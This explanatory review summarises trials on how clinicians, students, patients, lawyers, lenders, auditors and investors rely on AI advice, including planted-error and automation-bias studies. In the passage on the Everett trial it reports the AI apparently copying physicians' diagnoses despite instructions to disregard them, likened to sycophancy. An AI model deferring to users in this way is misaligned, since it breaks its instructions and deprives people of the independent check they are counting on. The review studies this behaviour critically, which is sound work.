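Self-ratings may fail to predict behaviour because people are poor judges of their own skill. In the French study, neither pupils' views of AI nor their self-rated habits of reflecting on their own thinking reliably predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. The self-rating questions may also cover the wrong knowledge. Someone can understand how a model learns, use it every day and follow ethical principles without knowing which of its answers about Python are wrong. Even relevant knowledge won't help if the person doesn't think of it at the right moment or finds checking too much work.

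A literacy score, like a trust rating, is a single number that doesn't change from one AI answer to the next. A better test would show people a mix of right and wrong answers, let them check the answers or ask follow-up questions, and record what they did with each one.

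## Trials with clinicians, medical students and patients

Physicians can judge a diagnosis for themselves, so they should notice an AI's errors more easily than lay users do. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan. One measured how much a language model helped the physicians, and the other measured how much they lost when some of its advice was wrong.

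In the first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes, or written patient cases. All could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4o. Experts graded their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and both groups spent about the same time per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

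According to LUMS, physicians still outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. That suggests a rule physicians could use to spot AI failures, such as "look again when the history contains a warning sign the AI hasn't mentioned". The trial didn't test whether teaching this rule would help.

In the second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 44 physicians received six vignettes with recommendations from GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1%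 of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If its physicians matched the other group on those three cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. The drop was probably larger among those who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

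Every participant in both trials had completed AI training, which lasted 20 hours according to LUMS and the second trial's abstract. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison, a limitation Sánchez (2026) points out for the second trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Therefore, neither the large gain nor the later loss shows whether the course helped physicians use AI well.

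The second trial also compared flawed advice with error-free advice, not with no AI. The estimated 62% on flawed cases is well above the 42.6% that physicians scored without AI in the first trial. This comparison is very rough because the trials had different participants and the cases may have differed in difficulty. But the results don't show that physicians would have done better without the AI, even though half of its advice was wrong.

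### Wrong advice from people

In a reply to the planted-error trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source may have this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident but wrong opinion may also mislead a physician. To show that automation is the cause, a trial would need a third group that received the same errors from a human source.

In a 2021 experiment of this kind, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This supports the objection and suggests that "automation bias" may be a misleading name for part of what these trials measure.

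If the objection is right, lessons about how AI works will probably protect physicians less than practice in checking recommendations from any source. But the harm remains, and AI could make it more common because a widely used model can repeat the same mistake to thousands of physicians, while a colleague's mistake usually reaches a few patients.

Automation bias also includes missing problems that a system doesn't flag. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was normal. They might do the same when a trusted colleague flags nothing, but the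 study didn't compare the two.

### When physicians do worse than the model

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit from access to a language model. It randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either conventional resources alone or conventional resources and GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 working without a physician scored 92%.

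The researchers wrote and refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The physicians may have received worse answers as a result, or they may have received good answers and rejected them. The trial can't separate these explanations. Reaching the right diagnosis earned only two of the 19 points for each case. Most of the points were for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them.

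*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same vignettes and scoring and got a better result. This is the trial from the discussion of pooled experiments, in which an AI compared its own assessment with the clinician's. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. In one workflow, the physician saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the other, the physician assessed the case first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system.

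For each trial, the table shows the share of the performance gap between unaided physicians and the model that physicians closed when they used the model. A physician who copied the model's answers would close 100% of the gap.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
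| First Lahore trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages, so small differences mean little. The difference between the first Lahore trial and the one by Goh and colleagues also can't be credited to training, because the physicians in Lahore started from a much lower score, used a later model and worked in a different health system.

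Everett and colleagues attribute their improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design. One likely reason for the improvement is that a facilitator showed every participant how to paste the whole case into the system, so the model had all the information and the physicians didn't need to know how to write a prompt. The participants also had more experience with generative AI than those in the earlier trial. When physicians went first, the 75% baseline came from their own initial answers, so some of their seven-point gain might have come from taking a second look at the case.

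Having the AI go second also made its diagnoses less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, compared with 3% when it hadn't. It was told to disregard the physician's input but still seems to have followed it at times. This resembles the sycophancy that Koyuturk and colleagues studied. To avoid it, the physician has to leave out their own diagnosis, or the software has to withhold it from the model.

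When physicians assessed a case before seeing the AI's assessment, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%. That ratio is better than the one people achieved in the pooled diagnostic datasets, but it depends on how often the model was right as well as how well physicians judged its advice.

### Experience as protection

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience helps radiologists resist wrong advice about mammograms. In their experiment, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

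In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. The table's last two columns show how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, with false AI finding |
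|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even very experienced radiologists did far worse on mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so the drops in performance also include any help readers got from right suggestions. The brain-scan experiment had readings without AI, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

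The most experienced readers may have resisted false findings on brain scans better than wrong BI-RADS categories because the findings were easier to check. A reader can look at the spot the software has marked and see whether it is an aneurysm. A suggested BI-RADS category doesn't point to a particular spot, so checking it means assessing the whole image again.

Doctors who interpret an image correctly may still follow an AI's wrong estimate when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside an AI's estimates of cancer risk. When the AI was wrong but the residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI's estimate in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only the category would have missed these errors.

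Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a larger study, led by Orson Xu, that compared lay people, medical students and physicians. Nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool's written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more likely to defer to it.

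If both figures are percentage points measured against the same baseline, explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 divided by 34).

Physicians in this study deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view. This is compatible with the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians who saw the AI's assessment first did at least as well as those who saw it second. The AI in that trial was much more accurate than unaided physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. Working out one's own answer first is most useful when there is a serious chance that the AI is wrong and the user can recognise the error.

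### Explanations and warning lights

Explanations don't always help clinicians catch a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute breathing problems. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

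The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some highlighted irrelevant features, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For example, a model might have relied on low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician had to notice the odd highlighting, work out what it meant and then decide how much to discount the prediction. The trial didn't test a failure rule such as "be wary of this model's diagnoses in patients over 80", which would have taken much less work to apply because every clinician knows the patient's age.

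A third trial from Lahore tested a simpler aid with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

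The rating came from three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red when the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when it was 100%, and orange in between. The physicians didn't need to know where ChatGPT fails, because the light marked which recommendations to examine.

This is encouraging evidence for confidence signals, but the planted errors may have made the lights look more useful than they would be in practice. Other models can easily disagree with an error a researcher inserted. If a misleading case led ChatGPT to make its own mistake, the other models might make it too, and the light could be green. The two parts of the aid also appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure helped.

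Asking physicians to judge the AI's reliability without giving them such information seems less promising. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians asked to judge the reliability of an AI's list of possible diagnoses were no more accurate than those who weren't. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

### Students who can't yet judge the answer

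Medical students know more about disease than most patients but have little experience diagnosing it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students who hadn't begun their main clinical training to three groups. All answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, another saw correct AI explanations, and the third saw plausible but misleading ones.

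Solan (2026) reports that students without explanations got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23% and those with misleading explanations 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so feeling unsure no longer helped them tell which answers to check.

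The questions seem to have been far too hard for these students, since 21% is close to the score from guessing among five options. This makes the contrast between the groups hard to interpret. When students answered wrongly after a misleading explanation, they picked the option it promoted 70% of the time, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. That option drew about 64% of all answers with misleading explanations and 20% without. Correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two points. Students who couldn't judge the content should have followed both kinds about equally, so the correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to an answer. The trial is good evidence that misleading explanations persuade novices, but weaker evidence that correct ones don't help them.

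*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this artificial test with a study of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians for a year. Students who used AI more later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy tended to score higher on critical thinking. Both measures were self-reported, so they don't show whether the students made better decisions.

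With an ordinary chatbot and no planted errors, students can benefit overall. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported being influenced more by the AI than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their answers. All of the students heard the lecture, so this study can't measure its effect either.

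### Where conversations with the public broke down

Patients also have to describe the case as well as judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

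The researchers also gave each model the full scenario directly. The table shows where relevant conditions got lost between the model and the participant's final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
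| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The first problem arose when participants described their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model discussed.

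The models also caused problems. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simple rule about which diseases the model gets wrong would not have warned the second participant, because the model could give the right advice for this one.

The second breakdown came when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore did little better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

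These two problems call for different knowledge. A rule such as "list all your symptoms, when they began and anything unusual you've done recently" could help with the first, and people can follow it without medical knowledge. The second requires telling likely diagnoses from unlikely ones, which most patients can't do. They may do better to ask the model which possibilities are dangerous and take that list to a doctor. The trial didn't test either approach.

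Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the best models now available are much better than the three they tested. Later models have done better on cases presented to them in full. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports one such comparison, which Brodeur and colleagues published in 2026. But the models in the UK trial already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped little. A newer chatbot would help patients more if it asked better questions and gave clearer advice about what to do next. The third Lahore trial used ChatGPT-5.1, but its participants were physicians reading prepared vignettes, so it can't show whether lay people now benefit more from these conversations.

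Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results in each scenario also didn't predict how hard people would find it. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could miss both breakdowns.

### The limits of vignettes and planted errors

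A vignette contains the information its writer considered relevant. In practice, clinicians have to decide what to ask, which examinations to do and which tests to order, and a model can fail because nobody entered an important fact. Pasting in a whole vignette removes this source of error, so it may make AI look more reliable than it would be on a ward. Vignettes also leave out things that could help clinicians catch an error, such as a patient's response to treatment or a chance to ask another question.

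Some studies come closer to real consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions during a spoken consultation, while physicians were still gathering information. The patients were simulated, so no one's health depended on the outcome.

Planted errors show what happens when an AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. In the second Lahore trial, half of the recommendations in one group were flawed, and in the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, a standard prediction added 2.9 points and a biased one subtracted 11.3, so clinicians would benefit on average if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased. This is only a rough estimate for practice, because clinicians may stop looking for errors that they rarely see.

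The kind of error also matters. Researchers want planted errors to be plausible and clinically important, but a model's own errors may be easier to spot, or may occur in the same cases that mislead physicians. A trial that used the model's own errors would need many more cases, especially if the model were accurate.

### Protocols that decide how to use the AI

Hospitals can also set rules for using an AI so that clinicians don't have to decide how much to rely on it in each case. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this approach in routine breast screening with about 106,000 women. Software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

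Gommers and colleagues published the completed results in 2026. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In an earlier analysis of the trial, the AI protocol reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Taib and colleagues found that readers missed cancers that the AI hadn't flagged. If this had happened often enough in the trial to outweigh the benefits of AI, more cancers should have appeared between screenings in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

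The protocol's designers still had to know how well the AI's risk scores separated high-risk from low-risk examinations, but individual radiologists didn't have to work this out from experience. The radiologists' own judgement still mattered because they decided whether a woman needed further tests. MASAI compared screening that used AI under a protocol with screening that used no AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the protocol. That would require a third group of radiologists who could use the same software as they liked. The trial also covered only one screening programme and one AI system, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

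Screening suits a protocol because the task is the same for every patient and the software produces a score. Colonoscopy is similar because software can mark a possible growth on the screen for the doctor to check immediately. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with such software and 40.4% without it. A chatbot answering a patient's open-ended question produces no comparable score or marked spot, so a protocol would need broader rules, such as sending everyone with certain symptoms to a doctor whatever the chatbot advises.

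A protocol also needs someone to monitor the AI's results over many patients. Before anyone had independently evaluated it, hundreds of US hospitals were using a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not easily have discovered this. Training them to be more critical of each alert would have been a poor substitute for measuring the model's error rate.

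Protocols that rely on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes also depend on clinicians keeping their skills. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could account for some of the fall.

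## Experiments with lawyers, legal clients, investors and auditors

A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists. A lender who accepts an AI's estimate of a borrower's risk may wait years to see whether the borrower repays, and an auditor who accepts an AI's valuation may never learn whether it was right. In theory, users need to know little about where an AI fails if they can check its answers quickly, but much more if checking is slow or impossible.

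### Law students with two kinds of AI tool

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI tools in a randomised trial with 127 law students. One was o1-preview, a now outdated OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them (retrieval-augmented generation). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The six tasks included writing an email to a client and drafting a contract.

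The table's quality and time figures come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The last row counts hallucinations, meaning false material such as invented cases. vLex, which sells Vincent, quotes these counts from the paper in *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, four of the six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
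| Time saved, five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Students wrote more clearly and organised their work better with either tool. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analysed a single document they had been given. Having the document may have made errors easier to catch, or the model may have had all the information it needed.

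Hallucinations were rare in every condition. Each condition should have produced about 254 pieces of work, so the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview affected at most 4% of them. If o1-preview made no difference, a gap of 11 to 4 or larger would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The counts leave out any errors students caught and removed, so they don't measure how well students told true material from false. Vincent may have made fewer errors to begin with, or its sources may have made errors easier to spot.

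LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) distinguishes invented cases from subtler errors, such as a real case that the AI describes wrongly or that doesn't apply. Looking up a case is enough to expose an invented one, but finding the subtler errors requires reading the case.

The checking rule from the theory can therefore justify checking for one kind of error but not the other. Suppose either error would take a lawyer ten hours to fix. If 1% of citations are invented, the expected loss is six minutes per citation, so a one-minute search for each case is worthwhile. Spending 20 minutes reading each case is worthwhile only if more than about 3% of the descriptions are wrong. A lawyer who knows only that "AI makes up cases" would do the search but might skip the reading even when it was worthwhile.

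### Strong and weak drafts

Students may find it easier to learn which tasks an AI is good at than which of its sentences are wrong. In an earlier trial with GPT-4, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. Participants correctly identified the tasks where GPT-4 had helped most, which would help them decide when to use it but not which parts of its answers to keep.

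A 2026 trial by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota came closer to testing the second skill. About 100 law students wrote a memo without AI, applying the law to a client's problem, and then revised it with AI. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Some students apparently accepted bad revisions even though having written a good analysis should have helped them reject those changes.

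Part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, because a memo that scored high partly through luck will tend to score lower in a second version, whatever the student does. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group for measuring this effect. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Schwarcz, one of the researchers, also thought fatigue and time pressure might have contributed.

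### Legal advice from a hidden source

Legal clients usually know less than law students and have to judge advice partly by how it reads. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran three online experiments with 288 people in the UK for *Objection Overruled!* (2024). Participants read answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers had written half of the answers each person saw, and ChatGPT-4o the other half.

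In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group gave similar ratings, 7.08 and 6.82. When another group knew who had written each answer, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher, so telling people that advice came from an AI didn't make them noticeably warier of it.

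In the third experiment, people could tell ChatGPT's answers from lawyers' only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have been written by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising an AI's style is also different from recognising its errors. Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether any of the advice was correct, so the results can't show whether people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's answers.

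A confident answer can hide a problem that is easy to check. In one question, a user asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibited. The lawyer inferred that the ticket probably concerned section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something other than what ChatGPT described. A client could look up the law's name without legal training, though the experiment gave people no reason to.

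The comparison may also have disadvantaged the lawyers. There were only three, they worked unpaid, and they had to give short answers of a kind lawyers seldom give clients. The ratings measure what people said they would feel confident doing, with no real dispute or money at stake.

### Predicting defaults and missed court dates

For many financial decisions, users have no source to check. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to use an algorithm's help to predict outcomes they could not look up. In one task, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. In the other, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be re-arrested or fail to appear in court. Participants did not need to be loan officers or judges.

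The algorithms were only moderately accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the loan algorithm would rate the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time. The figure for the pretrial algorithm was 66%. Each person judged 40 cases, and each prediction earned a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. The last row of the table isn't from the experiment. It shows what someone would score on the full set of cases by answering "30%" every time.

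| Condition | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the prediction, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| "30%" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The algorithm helped, but people who saw its predictions still scored slightly lower than they would have by giving the same answer every time. In both sets of cases, roughly 30% of people had a bad outcome. Knowing that figure would have helped most participants as much as the algorithm's advice did.

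Participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Those who felt more confident made no better predictions in any condition with the algorithm, and in two of the loan conditions they made worse ones. Participants who rated the algorithm as more accurate hadn't seen better predictions from it. Differences in its accuracy were hard to notice, because everyone in a task used the same algorithm and its accuracy varied only with which 40 cases a person got. Most participants also never saw any outcomes.

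People also didn't generally follow the algorithm more when its prediction was better. They did so in only one of ten comparisons, and followed it less in three. Their reliance varied with the defendant's race. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people who hadn't seen its prediction did, those who had seen it moved about 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and 12% for white defendants.

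### Outcomes that arrive late

Feedback made people's predictions worse, although it had helped people learn in the experiments with moving dots and assembly-line objects. After the first pretrial case, the share of people whose prediction exactly matched the algorithm's fell from 43% to an average of 26%. Many moved to extreme answers such as 0%, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no.

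A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was good. Suppose a borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting. A prediction of 20% scores higher on average (0.84) than a prediction of 0% (0.80). But the borrower repays four times out of five, and 0% then looks like the better prediction. In the dots experiment, by contrast, people learned each time whether the AI's answer had been right.

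Green and Chen note that such immediate feedback wouldn't be available in practice, because the loans in their data ran for three or five years. If an algorithm put the risk for a group of borrowers at 20% when it was really 30%, a lender would have to follow more than 100 loans to that group to have a good chance of noticing.

Lenders also see outcomes only for the loans they make. If an algorithm wrongly rates an applicant as risky and the lender refuses the loan, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved if released. Lenders can therefore learn much more from experience about borrowers whose risk the algorithm underestimated than about applicants whose risk it overestimated.

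People did learn something without seeing outcomes. Those who had to predict before seeing the algorithm's prediction did better on that first attempt than people who never saw the algorithm (0.799 compared with 0.757 for loans). Green and Chen suggest that seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases trained them. This could help a new loan officer who would otherwise wait years for feedback. But someone who learns to judge cases from an algorithm may also learn its mistakes and then find them harder to spot.

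### Auditors and contradictory evidence

Auditors often have to judge estimates that have no clearly correct answer. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors from the four largest accounting firms treat the same evidence differently when it comes from an AI. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The 170 participants averaged about four years' experience, but only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

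The auditors reviewed a fictitious bank's allowance for loans that customers might not repay. Evidence from the auditors' firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors learned that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. The bank had based its own estimate on detailed market data in some versions of the case and on its staff's judgement in others. The table shows the average correction auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

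| Basis of the bank's estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Staff judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank's estimate looked objective, auditors who received contrary evidence from an AI proposed a much smaller correction than those who received it from another source. Yet both groups agreed about equally strongly that their firm considered the source credible. The bank had also ignored the least favourable of three price indices, which was a reason to doubt its estimate whatever the source of the contrary evidence.

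This is evidence of a bias against AI as a source. It doesn't show whether auditors can tell good AI evidence from bad, because the evidence was the same in every condition. The evidence for an interaction between the source and the bank's method is also weaker than it appears from the averages, because the interaction was statistically significant only when 29 auditors who misremembered details of the case were excluded.

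Later experiments tested what makes accounting professionals more willing to rely on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy figure increased reliance on an algorithm less than it increased reliance on a human adviser, especially in financial reporting. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Commerford and Ulla examined whether an algorithm's ability to learn affects reliance when estimates are uncertain. Gies College of Business (2025) concludes from their work that how a firm describes this ability influences users' trust and reliance.

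### Investors advised by chatbots

A chatbot's financial advice can be right for one client and wrong for another. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues studied this problem with 60 people at a university. Each played an investor with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now outdated model, asked about these preferences and then discussed four stocks. Participants ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores.

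A correlation of 1 means the two rankings matched, and 0 means they were unrelated. The average was 0.11 with a chatbot that didn't use the investor's preferences and 0.31 with one that did. For the second chatbot, the correlation was 0.48 when it had recorded most of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it hadn't, so people in the latter case tended to prefer the wrong stocks.

These errors arose naturally in conversation. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the chatbot sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. The averages imply that only about seven of the 29 people were in the group with the negative correlation, so that correlation is very uncertain. People who misunderstood their assigned investor might have ranked the stocks badly even without a chatbot.

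Participants' ratings hardly reflected the quality of the advice. They trusted the chatbot that ignored their preferences about as much as the one that took them into account, and felt about equally understood by both. They were more willing to use a chatbot with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted chatbot.

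Part of this advice is easy to check, even for a client who can't predict share prices. Before discussing stocks, the client could ask the chatbot to list the preferences it has recorded, then correct any mistakes. The researchers didn't test this, and it won't help clients who misunderstand the terms.

Some financial questions have several reasonable answers, so even an expert can't classify advice on them as right or wrong. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products. Each participant then received one of two portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, that OpenAI models had produced from identical information, and could revise their choice.

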